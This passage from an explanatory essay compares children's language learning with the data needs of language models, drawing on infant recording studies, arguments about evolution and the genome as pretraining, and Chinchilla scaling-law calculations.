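*EgoBabyVLM* (Lin, Rust and colleagues, 2026) used more video and a harder test. It trained two kinds of model on 863 hours of video from BabyView, a collection of head-camera recordings from 31 children. One matches pictures with sentences, much as Vong's does, and the other learns to write captions. The test used words from each model's own training transcripts, including rare ones, and covered nouns, adjectives and eight grammatical constructions. The matching model scored 53.6 percent and the captioning model 50.5 percent,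 while guessing would score 50 percent. The same designs trained on a similar amount of captioned photographs scored 66.5 and 61.9 percent.

They trace the difference to how closely the words fit the pictures. To measure this, they used an existing model to score the similarity of every sentence and its own picture, then shuffled the sentences and scored the mismatched pairs. Their measure of alignment is

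$$\mathcal{A} = \mathrm{JSD}(P \,\|\, Q),$$

where $P$ is the distribution of scores for the true pairs, $Q$ is the distribution for the shuffled pairs, and JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 when the two are identical to 1 when they do not overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916 and instructional videos 0.193. The children's recordings scored 0.012, so by this measure a parent's sentence fits the view at that moment hardly better than a sentence picked at random.

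Lin and colleagues then deliberately paired photographs with the wrong captions. The matching model scored 65.9 with a quarter of the captions shuffled, 64.6 with half and 61.2 with three quarters. It fell to chance only when every caption was wrong. Such a model can therefore learn when three captions in four are wrong. Everyday talk must be much less closely tied to what is in view than those captions were to the photographs, or be harder to learn from in some other way, perhaps because the utterances are half as long as the captions.

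Vong's more encouraging result may be largely due to its setting, with one child, one house, the same toys every day and a test on familiar things. Even the larger collection covers only part of what a child sees, since a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (2026) uses a newer BabyView release with 2,701 hours from 51 children, but the child with the most usable video contributes only 192 hours, or about sixteen days of waking time.

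Lin and colleagues have turned their test into an open competition. Entrants may train only on the 863 hours, so they can't use any component already trained on web data. If a new design closes much of the gap with ordinary vision-and-language models, that will be good evidence that the gap was due to the method rather than the amount of data.

A Princeton group's audio recordings come much closer to capturing everything a child hears. *First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (2026) describes how the group recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. In *The Richness of Experience*, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues (2026) then built a separate model for each of eight of the children, using between 6 million and 27 million words of speech from around the child.

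The model begins with random parameters and receives speech in the order the child heard it. Its first part assigns every 20 milliseconds of sound to one of 512 categories, and its second part learns to predict the next category. At the end of each day, the model trains again on samples of earlier speech, mostly recent, as a rough counterpart to memory replay during sleep. Raviv and colleagues count a word as learned once the model has confidently predicted its sounds in at least fifteen places.

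After one to two years' worth of speech, the eight models had categories for 36 to 38 of the 39 English phonemes, the distinct sounds that make up words. They went on to learn thousands of words. On a standard checklist of 649 early words, each model reached successive milestones within 22 days of its child on average. Much of this agreement in timing comes from fitting the models to the children. Raviv and colleagues set the rate of learning from the age at which the child understood 50 words, and the timing of the second part from the age at which the child knew about half the checklist. They then chose the amount of replay that best matched the child's progress. They also extrapolated the children's curves after 16 months, when the reports of comprehension stopped.

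The model learned words from this amount of speech with no dictionary and no built-in idea of what a word is. When Raviv and colleagues gave one child's model only 10 percent of her daily speech, it learned none of the words on the checklist in two years. With 30 percent it learned 80 words, and with 70 percent it learned about nine tenths of what it learned from all of the speech. Their rule requires fifteen correct predictions, which in itself lowers the score when there is less speech, though they report that reasonable changes to their criteria did not alter the main results.

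Repetition mattered as much as quantity. The model needed 25 to 30 passes through each day's speech. The child heard about 10 million words a year, so her model processed the equivalent of 250 to 300 million. Nobody knows whether an infant's brain does anything comparable during sleep.

"Learning a word" also means less here than it does for the child. The parents reported which words their child understood, whereas the model can predict how "ball" will continue after the first sound but has never had any contact with a ball. The speech was also artificial. The group transcribed the recordings and had a computer read the transcripts aloud in clear voices, which removed the household noise and most of the intonation. Raviv's models find words in sound without attaching meaning to them, and Vong's model attaches meanings to words that somebody else has already found, while a child does both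 at once.

### What the models may be missing

A child takes in the same event through several senses at once, which Caroline Rowland and her colleagues count among her advantages. Experiments have tested a simple version of this by adding images or video to text, and so far it hasn't helped. BabyLM's 2024 edition had a track for models that learn from both images and text, with no limit on the number of images, and no entry beat the organisers' baselines. The best entries averaged 61.3 on the text tests, well below GPT-BERT's 75.7, although half the words in the suggested training set were picture captions, so the kind of text differed too. Lin and colleagues compared two text models before and after training with video. With the children's recordings, one model's score on language tests fell from 72.4 to 71.4 and the other's from 58.8 to 54.6. For current methods, adding a second sense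 does not reduce the number of words needed, but a method that combined the senses better might still benefit.

Social cues could solve the problem of loose alignment, because a child can tell from a glance or a pointing finger which few words are about something in view. Two infant studies suggest that these cues matter a good deal. In an experiment led by Victoria Leong, described in HealthDay's *Talking To Your Baby?* (2026), 42 nine-month-olds heard three invented languages from speakers on a screen. Two speakers wore dark glasses that hid or partly hid their eyes, and the infants learned only the language of the speaker whose eyes were fully visible. In an older study, *Foreign-language experience in infancy* (2003), Kuhl, Tsao and Liu found that American infants of the same age learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from visitors who played with them, but learned nothing from recordings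 of the same speakers. The results differ on whether infants can learn from a screen, but in both studies infants learned from speech in one social setting and not from the same kind of speech in another.

Eye contact can't be essential, since blind children learn to talk. Leong's team notes that a smile or the child's name can also signal that something deserves attention. None of the models so far has a way to use such signals. A head camera may capture a parent's face or finger, but it doesn't record where the child is looking. Oppenheimer's *Baby Geniuses* (2026) describes how the psychologist Chen Yu fits infants and their parents with eye trackers in a laboratory furnished as an apartment. In *Embodied attention and word learning by toddlers* (2012), Yu and Linda Smith found that toddlers learned a toy's name best if the parent said it while the toy filled the child's view, often because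 the child was holding it. If most of a child's word learning happens at such moments, the average quality of her data over all her waking hours will understate the quality of the data she learns words from.

Holding the toy is also a choice, and many psychologists think choice matters most. Alison Gopnik, who compares children with AI in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026), has long argued that children learn as scientists do, by forming ideas about what causes what and testing them. Held and Hein separated choice from sensory input in *Movement-produced stimulation in the development of visually guided behavior* (1963). They raised kittens in the dark except for sessions in a carousel, where one kitten's walking moved a second kitten in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walking kitten learned to guide its paws by sight and to avoid a drop, but the passenger did so only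 after it had been free to move around on its own.

Models that learn from head-camera video don't choose what they see. The video does reflect an active learner's choices, because the child decided where to turn and what to pick up. But she chose according to what she didn't yet know, and the gaps in the model's knowledge may be different. BabyLM's third edition opened a track in which a model can interact with another model as it learns, and Raviv and colleagues name a model that can act on its surroundings as a future step. None of the results above comes from a learner that chose its own data, so this explanation is almost untested.

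Innate structure is the remaining candidate explanation, and experiments have at least narrowed the claim that it is needed. Vong's network learned what some common nouns refer to without any built-in assumptions about language. Jess Sullivan, a psychologist who helped collect the recordings, told Scientific American that she used to think this was impossible without specific machinery in the mind, and that the study had changed her view. In the same article, Smith cautioned that what a machine can do is not evidence of how children do it. There is similar evidence for syntax, since GPT-BERT has no built-in grammar and its grammar scores still came close to human judgements after training on about as many words as a child hears.

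Attempts to build linguistic knowledge into the models have not helped so far. In the 2024 BabyLM challenge, entries that did so scored about seven points lower than others, after Mueller and colleagues controlled for other differences in approach. But researchers may have built in the wrong knowledge. Even without such additions, a standard network learns some patterns more readily than others. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024), Kallini and colleagues trained GPT-2 on versions of the BabyLM corpus altered to follow rules found in no human language, for instance by reversing or scrambling the words. GPT-2 learned these less readily than English, which is evidence against some critics' claim that such a model learns any statistical pattern equally well.

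Children's innate advantages may have little to do with language. A newborn might already expect objects to persist, faces to matter, and people's actions to have purposes. Such expectations would help most with the everyday knowledge that BabyLM models lack. None of these experiments gives a model similar expectations at the start.

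## Does evolution count as pretraining?

A newborn's brain, unlike a network with random parameters, grows from genes that natural selection has shaped over hundreds of millions of years. If that history counts as training, the first step of the argument fails, because people do not become competent on little data.

In *A critique of pure learning*, the neuroscientist Zador (2019) makes this case from animal behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of very different shapes, and a pup raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs its own species' burrow. These animals have had no time to learn from large amounts of data, so Zador concludes that most of their behaviour comes from the genome. Neural networks have to get from training what animals get from both evolution and experience. He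 suggests that training on labelled examples, usually called "supervised learning", could about as accurately be called "supervised evolution".

Human babies can do much less at birth than colts, but they may also have some innate abilities. They can tell faces apart soon after birth, and monkeys that had never seen a face preferred faces the first time they saw them. *Complex computation from developmental priors* even lists the recognition of face-like shapes in the womb among the abilities that development seems to build in. Inheritance can also prepare an animal to learn. When rat pups first explore outside the nest, cells in the hippocampus immediately begin to map the place. The pups inherit the tendency to make maps but learn the content of each map from experience. Zador suspects that children's language circuits work in a similar way.

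### How much fits in a genome

Patel's main objection, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network. He puts it at 3 gigabytes, which is too high. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, and each is one of four letters, so it takes two bits to record:

$$3\times10^{9}\ \text{base pairs}\;\times\;2\ \text{bits}\;=\;6\times10^{9}\ \text{bits}\;=\;750\ \text{megabytes}$$

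*Lost in translation* gives the same number of bits and compares it to an old compact disc. The 3-gigabyte figure is the size of a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter. People carry two copies of the genome, one from each parent, but the second adds little information because the two are so similar.

The correction makes Patel's objection four times stronger. He guesses that frontier models have about five trillion parameters. At two bytes each, those parameters would take up 10 terabytes, as much data as about 13,000 genomes.

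Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and much of the rest keeps cells alive and dividing, as it does in yeast. Patel notes that just 1 to 2 percent of the genome codes for proteins, or 7.5 to 15 megabytes. Nobody has a good estimate of the brain's share, but this is probably too low an upper limit, because some of the remaining DNA controls when and where cells use their genes.

The genome is also much too small to list the brain's connections. Zador assumes $10^{11}$ neurons with a thousand connections each. Identifying one of those neurons takes 37 bits, so listing every connection would take $3.7\times10^{15}$ bits, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons and some 7,000 connections, and its genome has room to specify them all. The human genome can only give rules for growing a brain, and *Lost in translation* infers that much of the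 brain's organisation must differ from person to person.

A second reason to doubt that babies inherit anything like a pretrained language model is that writing is only about five thousand years old. Natural selection has had almost no time to adapt people to it, let alone to contract law or Python.

### What a short rule can do

The storage objection shows that a genome cannot contain learned weights. It doesn't show that a genome contributes little to learning, because a very short rule can save a very large amount of data. A standard result in learning theory makes this precise for a learner that chooses from a finite set of hypotheses:

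$$m \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right)$$

Here $H$ is the set of hypotheses the learner can choose from, $|H|$ is the number of hypotheses in it, and $\ln$ is the natural logarithm. The learner sees $m$ training examples, which must be drawn at random from the same source as the test cases. $\varepsilon$ is the largest fraction of new cases the learner may get wrong, and $\delta$ is the risk we accept that it will do worse. If $H$ contains the right hypothesis, and the learner picks any hypothesis that fits all $m$ examples, then $m$ examples are enough.

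A hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases fits all $m$ examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m \le e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $|H|$ such hypotheses, so the probability that any of them fits every example is at most $|H|e^{-\varepsilon m}$. If we require this bound to be at most $\delta$ and solve for $m$, we get the formula.

Suppose a network is learning to tell whether a picture contains a snake. It divides each picture into 1,000 patches, and 1,000 on-off switches for each patch determine what it detects there. That makes a million switches and $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ hypotheses, so $\ln|H|$ is about 693,000. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.01, the network needs 69 million labelled pictures according to the formula.

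If a built-in rule makes the network use the same switch settings in every patch, only 1,000 switches remain to be set. $\ln|H|$ then falls to 693 and, by the formula, the number of pictures needed falls a thousandfold, to about 70,000. The rule fits in a line of code and contains no information about what snakes look like. A genome would need space only for the rule, not for the 999,000 settings that the network no longer has to learn separately. Engineers have used much the same rule for decades in convolutional networks, whose design partly came from studies of the visual cortex. Zador expects that evolution has found other such rules that nobody has yet identified.

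The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but real networks often learn from far fewer, so we can't use it to measure how large the human advantage is. The restriction also reduces the number of examples needed only if the rule is true. If snakes on the left of a picture looked nothing like snakes on the right, the restricted network would never learn to recognise both, however many pictures it received.

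### Removing what players already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, measured how much people rely on priors when they learn something new. They built a simple platform game in which the player has to collect a key and reach a door while avoiding spikes and monsters, and they didn't tell players the goal. They then redrew the game in several versions that hid different kinds of clues but kept the layout and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version.

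| Version of the game | Average time to finish |
|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 minutes |
| Ladders that need an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 minutes |
| Objects replaced by plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space filled with textures, so that usable surfaces don't stand out | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of monsters | 6.1 minutes |
| As with the textures, but with no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 minutes |
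| Plain blocks hidden among decoys | 7.7 minutes |
| All these visual clues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

In the last version, players moved around almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. So many gave up that the researchers had to more than double the pay. The average number of deaths might have been higher if everyone had finished.

To check whether the redrawn games were simply harder to make out visually, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or which surfaces were usable made no significant difference to the program, as one would expect of a learner with no prior knowledge of such things. But it took nearly twice as long when things that behaved alike no longer looked alike. They attributed this to the program's convolutional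 network, which has a built-in bias towards treating similar-looking things the same way.

In the original version of the smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses and the program needed about 4 million. When new pictures removed the meaning of the objects, people needed 6,500 and the program still needed about 4 million. The gap shrank from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold, so the hidden clues account for only a small part of it. But these players still had many other priors, such as knowing that things fall down, that the left arrow key moves a character left and that games have goals. In the main game, turning gravity sideways and reversing the keys each raised players' time to nearly three minutes.

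Priors can also mislead. In another game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess and went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did, because it found prizes by chance in the empty space.

The experiment shows that quick learning depends heavily on priors, but it cannot show where those priors came from, because the players were adults. Nobody inherits the knowledge that keys open doors, but people may inherit the expectation that the world consists of separate objects, since infants seem to have a primitive version of it at two months. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues point out that the earlier a prior appears in infancy, the more removing it hurt their players' performance.

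When an ability appears early, that suggests it is inherited but doesn't prove it, because a two-month-old has already spent several hundred hours awake and could have learned it. Telling inheritance from learning requires testing animals that have missed the relevant experience. The monkeys that had never seen a face are evidence for inheritance, while the kittens carried passively in a carousel are evidence that avoiding a drop takes practice. The answer quite likely varies between priors.

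### Wiring rules

Zador proposes that evolution supplied rules for wiring the brain. He calls the compression of a huge wiring diagram into a small genome the genomic bottleneck, and thinks it may be an advantage. A genome that can't store every detail has to keep general patterns, which are more likely to be useful in new situations. The Transmitter's *What the brain can teach artificial neural networks* proposes that engineers copy the bottleneck so that networks can learn from far less data.

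Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, a team that includes Zador, tested how far a network's wiring can be compressed. They gave every neuron in a network a label made of ones and zeros. A second, much smaller network, which plays the part of the genome, receives the labels of any two neurons and returns the strength of the connection between them. The experiment then runs in a loop:

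1. The large network trains briefly on its task.
2. The small network learns to reproduce the large network's connection strengths as well as it can.
3. The small network generates a new large network, which replaces the old one, and the loop begins again.

For recognising handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 parameters and the small one 1,973, a 322-fold compression. Before any training of its own, a freshly generated large network got 94 percent of digits right, compared with 10 percent for guessing and 98 percent for a fully trained network. With 1,038-fold compression, it got 79 percent. On the video game BeamRider, a 3,570-fold compression preserved nearly all the performance. *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (2026) extends the approach to networks with feedback connections and again finds heavily compressed solutions that perform as well as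 directly trained ones on two tasks.

These results show that a small genome can encode a skill. There is only weak evidence that it also makes an animal learn faster, which is what matters for sample efficiency. In a harder test with photographs of ten kinds of object, Shuvaev and colleagues found that a compressed network started at a higher score but then improved at the same rate as any other network with that score. A genome built for digits slightly slowed learning on pictures of clothing. One built for the photographs helped with house numbers, as much as copying all the original weights would have. When only the first two layers came from the genome, the network learned house numbers faster than one with those layers copied directly. So the bottleneck sometimes extracts features that are useful for other tasks, but not reliably.

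The method also differs from natural evolution because what the large network learns goes straight back into the genome. Biologists call this Lamarckian inheritance. Animals don't normally pass on traits this way, so a child isn't born knowing the French her mother learned.

Midler and Pan Vazquez (2025), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, removed that shortcut. They trained each network in a population briefly, selected the ones that performed best, and bred the next generation from the weights those networks had before training. Selection could therefore favour networks that learn well, but could not pass on what they had learned. The task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. After 4,000 generations, the untrained networks were no better at the task than the first generation had been, but they needed only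 148 passes through the data to master it, compared with 1,597 for a network with random weights.

That is a tenfold gain in speed, but not quite in sample efficiency, because the networks saw the same small set of facts each time. Selection and final training also used the same task, so the experiment doesn't show that the networks would learn a new task faster. On a second task, balancing a pole, the method produced no network that performed better than an untrained one. The "genome" in Midler and Pan Vazquez is also the network's full set of weights. Nobody has yet evolved a small genome that lets a network learn a wide range of new tasks from little data.

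### Rewards and learning rules

Adam Marblestone, a former DeepMind researcher who now runs Convergent Research, suggests instead that evolution's main contribution was a large set of loss and reward functions (Dwarkesh Podcast, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*). A loss function measures the error that training reduces. Language models mostly use one, but Marblestone thinks the brain has many, which switch on in different areas and at different ages and so form a curriculum.

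He draws on Byrnes's theory that the brain has a learning part, mainly the cortex, and a steering part, made up of older regions with innate reactions. Suppose the steering part contains a crude detector that makes a child flinch when something small and dark moves quickly towards her. Other circuits learn to predict the flinch, using everything she knows about the world. The word "spider" soon predicts it, so hearing that there is a spider on her back alarms her even if she sees nothing. Evolution had to specify only the detector and a way of learning to predict the flinch. Patel says in the interview that a reward function can be one line of code, so a thousand of them would take up very little of the genome.

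Marblestone's evidence comes from catalogues of cell types in the mouse brain. The steering regions contain thousands of unusual kinds of cell, whereas the cortex has fewer kinds and repeats them. He argues that innate circuits need special cells because, without learning, a neuron can find its intended partner only if the two carry matching molecules. The catalogues fit his theory, but they don't show what most of these cells do, and the same regions also control breathing, temperature and hunger. Marblestone calls the whole idea a hunch, and he told Patel he didn't know how much of the genome goes into all this.

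The video-game study shows that a reward function can reduce the data a program needs. A standard reinforcement learning program, rewarded only for finishing, was still far from finishing the smaller game after 10 million steps. A program with an additional reward for curiosity finished in about 4 million. But people needed only 3,000 steps, so most of the gap remains even with this simple form of curiosity. Byrnes himself expects the explanation to be more about how the brain learns than what it finds rewarding.

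Third, evolution might have supplied a better learning rule, which could also be compact. Marblestone said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that each area of the cortex might learn to predict any part of its input from any other part, not just what comes next. The success of GPT-BERT, which was trained mostly to fill in blanks, loosely fits this idea. Marblestone also cites evidence that dopamine signals the difference between the reward an animal expected and the reward it got. This lets the animal learn at every step, instead of only from a final score, as language models do in reinforcement learning.

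But engineers already know that second trick. DeepMind's Atari-playing programs used a version of it a decade ago and still needed millions of moves to learn simple games. Neuroscientists don't know what learning rule the cortex uses, and it may be no better than the one that trains artificial networks. Brain cells are slow and noisy and mostly have access to local signals, so evolution may have found a rule that suits them but would work poorly on computer chips.

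### Charging for evolution

Counting evolution as training requires a way to measure it. Zador treats it as data. Natural selection acted on quadrillions of animals, and if all their experience counts as human training data, a person is far less sample-efficient than any language model.

Almost none of that experience reached the child, though. Selection responds only to how many offspring an animal leaves, and everything it has retained has to fit into a 750-megabyte genome. To explain why a child learns quickly, we should count what she inherited. Her ancestors' experience matters when we ask what it would take to produce such a learner from nothing. But then we should also count the decades of experiments, most of which failed, that led researchers to the design a language model inherits.

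The other way to count evolution is as computation. Ajeya Cotra did this in a 2020 draft report on when to expect "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. According to Epoch AI's summary, she used several biological quantities as rough guides, or anchors, to the computation that training might need. Her lifetime anchor is the computation one brain performs from birth to age 32, about $10^{27}$ arithmetic operations, which she adjusted to $10^{28}$. Her evolution anchor is the computation performed by all nervous systems since the first neurons. She assumed that about $10^{21}$ animals were alive at any time, each computing on average as much as a nematode worm, and got $10^{41}$ operations.

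The two figures differ by a factor of ten trillion, and Cotra gave neither much weight, assigning 5 percent to the lifetime anchor and 10 percent to the evolution anchor. She thought the lifetime figure was too low, partly because human inventions are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts. Outside estimates put the largest training runs of 2025 at several times $10^{26}$ operations, not far below her unadjusted lifetime figure, and none of them produced a learner as quick as a child. If her estimate of the brain's computation is roughly right, a lifetime's worth of computation is not enough by itself to produce such a learner, and a good inheritance from evolution is an obvious candidate for what is missing.

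The evolution anchor is a poor guide for the opposite reason. Natural selection tries random changes and keeps what works, whereas training calculates which way to shift each parameter, so engineers should need far fewer trials. But the count leaves out the computation for simulating the animals' environment, which rerunning evolution would also require. Cotra also considered a genome anchor, which assumes a model with about as many parameters as the genome has bytes. She put it at about $10^{33}$ operations and gave it a weight of 10 percent.

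If the inheritance is compact, nobody needs to rerun evolution. Engineers already write wiring patterns, loss functions and learning rules into their training code, and convolutional networks show that researchers can find a powerful prior by studying the brain and trying things out. But a short program can take a long time to find. There are $2^{8000}$ possible programs only a kilobyte long, and testing just one properly may require training a whole model. A research group might find evolution's contribution next year if it is one general principle, but the search could take decades if it is a thousand separate rewards that selection tuned one by one. Nobody yet knows which is closer to the truth.

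## Would a model as large as the brain need as little data?

Natural selection also gave people very large brains, and size may matter because larger neural networks learn more from each example. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen, says that loss falls more steeply with added data in larger models, and calls this one of the most universal observations about neural networks. If the brain's size explains why people need so little data, today's methods may need only bigger computers to learn as efficiently.

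### Synapses and parameters

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron influences another. Its strength changes as an animal learns, so it is the natural counterpart of a parameter. *Unraveling Brain Microcircuits, Dendritic Spines, and Synaptic Processing Using Multiple Complementary Approaches* estimates that the human cortex has about 100 trillion spines, the tiny protrusions on which many of its synapses sit. The LessWrong post assumes 150 trillion synapses for the whole brain. Researchers usually get such totals by multiplying the number of neurons by the average number of synapses per neuron. Even the number of neurons is uncertain, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, argues that it could be anywhere from 61 to 99 billion.

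The sizes of the leading closed models are estimates too, made by outsiders because the developers don't publish them. Patel's figure of five trillion parameters is a guess, and the LessWrong post uses a rumoured ten trillion for Anthropic's Claude Mythos. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) estimates a model's size by asking it about obscure facts, on the principle that every stored fact takes up some room in the parameters. When Li tried the method on models of known size, 72 percent of the estimates were within a factor of two and 86 percent within a factor of three. Even if Patel's guess is three times too low, the brain has more than six synapses for each of the model's parameters.

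It is less clear that a synapse and a parameter do the same amount of computation. Beniaguev, Segev and London, in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), needed a network five to eight layers deep to imitate a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, which suggests that counting synapses underestimates the brain's computational capacity. But the LessWrong post points out that they didn't test how many biological neurons it would take to imitate an artificial one. Byrnes adds that much of a neuron's complexity may do nothing useful. Similarly, engineers describe a transistor with a 22-parameter physical model, even though it acts only as a switch in a computer.

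Another difficulty, raised by Gwern, is that if each synapse is worth thousands of parameters, GPT-3 has less than a hundred-thousandth of the brain's capacity. That is hard to believe given how much the model has learned.

### The Chinchilla formula

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted the best-known one, usually called the Chinchilla formula after the model they then built:

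$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because nobody can be sure what a writer will say next. $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the loss added by using a finite network, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ determine how quickly these two terms shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

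In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found that the constants published by Hoffmann's group were wrong. They recovered the results of about 240 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a graph, and the published formula didn't fit those results. Hoffmann's group had rounded the exponents too much, and their fitting software had stopped too early.

| Constants | $E$ | $A$ | $\alpha$ | $B$ | $\beta$ |
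|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 1.69 | 406.4 | 0.34 | 410.7 | 0.28 |
| Corrected | 1.82 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The Chinchilla model has 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. With the corrected constants, its size penalty is 0.081 and its data penalty is 0.075. An infinitely large model would have no size penalty, so it could have a data penalty of 0.156 and still reach the same loss. That would take about 190 billion tokens, a little under a seventh of what Chinchilla used.

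### How much data could size save?

Patel uses the same reasoning in *The data black hole at the center of AI* to reject the argument from brain size. He says that, starting from a compute-optimal model, even increasing the number of parameters to infinity would cut the data needed by a factor of only about ten. A model is compute-optimal if its developer divided the computation between size and data to get the lowest loss.

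His figure is easy to check. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a model with 1 percent more parameters gets about 1 percent fewer tokens. At the best division, a small shift either way makes no difference, because the two penalties change by equal and opposite amounts:

$$\alpha\,\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} = \beta\,\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The size penalty is therefore $\beta/\alpha$ times the data penalty, and the two together come to $(1+\beta/\alpha)\,B/D^{\beta}$. An infinitely large model trained on $D_\infty$ tokens has only the data penalty $B/D_\infty^{\beta}$. If we set this equal to the compute-optimal model's total, we get

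$$\frac{D}{D_\infty} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This is about 8.5 with the published exponents and about 7 with the corrected ones, so Patel's "~10" is roughly right. A brain-sized model would save less. Going from five trillion to 100 trillion parameters, again from a compute-optimal start, cuts the data needed by a factor of only four or five.

This also makes it less important to know how many parameters a synapse is worth. Even if it is worth a thousand, the brain is still smaller than an infinite network, so its size can't reduce the data it needs by more than infinite size would.

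The saving is larger when the original model is small for its data. Compute-optimal training uses roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers train some small models on far more because small models are cheap to run. Meta trained the smallest version of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 per parameter. It trained the largest version, with 405 billion parameters, on about the same amount.

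| Original model | Saving at infinite size, published constants | Saving, corrected constants |
|---|---|---|
| Compute-optimal | 8.5 times | 7 times |
| 405 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 5 times | 11 times |
| 8 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 55 times | 166 times |

Most of the 166-fold saving doesn't require a giant network. With the corrected constants, a model of about 34 billion parameters could match the 8-billion-parameter one after 640 billion tokens, a 23-fold saving. Going from there to infinite size gives the usual further factor of seven. So training corpora are so much larger than children's word counts partly because developers chose to keep their models small.

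Even so, these savings are far less than a hundred-thousandfold. With the corrected constants, they would shrink the gap between 15 trillion tokens and an adult's words from 75,000-fold to about 450-fold for the small Llama and nearly 7,000-fold for the large one.

With the corrected constants, the formula implies that an infinitely large model trained on an adult's 200 million words (about 260 million tokens) would predict text about as well as a compute-optimal model with 70 million parameters and just under two billion training tokens. That compute-optimal model is little more than half the size of the small GPT-2 that Feng and colleagues trained on children's conversations.

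### How far can we trust the formula?

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted their formula to models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. A network with 100 trillion parameters is about 6,000 times as large as the largest of these models, and 260 million tokens is about a twentieth of the smallest dataset.

Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, show how quickly such predictions can diverge. They fitted the formula to four published sets of training runs, then looked for other constants that matched each set at least as well. When they extended the predictions to 300 times the largest amount of computation in the data, the most optimistic and most pessimistic fits differed by factors of 14 to 146 in the computation needed to reach a given loss. Some of this difference arose because the standard fitting method didn't always find the best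 constants. But in an artificial example, two fits within 1 percent of the best possible still differed 75-fold.

The formula is also least reliable where a model's size and its data are most out of proportion. Besiroglu and colleagues found that it fitted five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter badly, and they excluded those runs from their main analysis. Some of the runs had losses up to 70 percent higher than models with similar computing budgets, for unclear reasons. A brain-sized model trained on a person's words would have fewer than three tokens per *million* parameters.

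Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, think the trouble is that the Chinchilla formula simply adds the two penalties. In the runs they studied, extra parameters helped more when there was more data to go with them. They put the sum of the penalties inside a further exponent $k$:

$$L(N,D) = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

The new formula predicted held-out runs considerably better in most of the tests. The derivation above still works, because two models have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. On Videau's two full sets of runs, the original formula implies savings of about 14 and 8 at infinite size, while the new one implies about 8 and 3. If the new formula is right, Patel's estimate may overstate how much data a larger model saves.

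These uncertainties could easily change the factor of seven to three or twenty. For it to reach a hundred thousand, the two exponents, if they were equal, would both have to be about 0.06 instead of about 0.35. A tenfold increase in data would then remove only 13 percent of the data penalty, whereas in the fitted models it removes roughly half.

However, a different way of training could change the formula. Under an earlier scaling law by Kaplan and colleagues (2020), a developer with ten times the computation should make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and data should grow about equally. They attributed part of the difference to the earlier team's learning-rate schedule, which controls how much the parameters change at each step. The team hadn't matched the schedule to the length of each run. Later researchers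 have also blamed how the team counted parameters and tuned its training.

The Chinchilla runs also made less than one full pass through their text, so a model trained on less text had fewer updates to its parameters. The data penalty therefore reflects both seeing few examples and making few updates. A learner can reduce the second disadvantage by going over the same material many times. In experiments with strong regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting the quirks of its data, size also helped more than usual when text was scarce.

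Finally, the calculation holds loss equal, but equal loss needn't mean equal ability. Gwern notes that even GPT-2 seems to predict the next token better than people do, yet people are far more capable at nearly everything else. He suggests that people may be better at predicting the tokens that matter. If so, a brain-sized model could have a poor average loss after 200 million words and still reason well, but the formula gives no reason to expect that.

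### Is the brain a very large language model?

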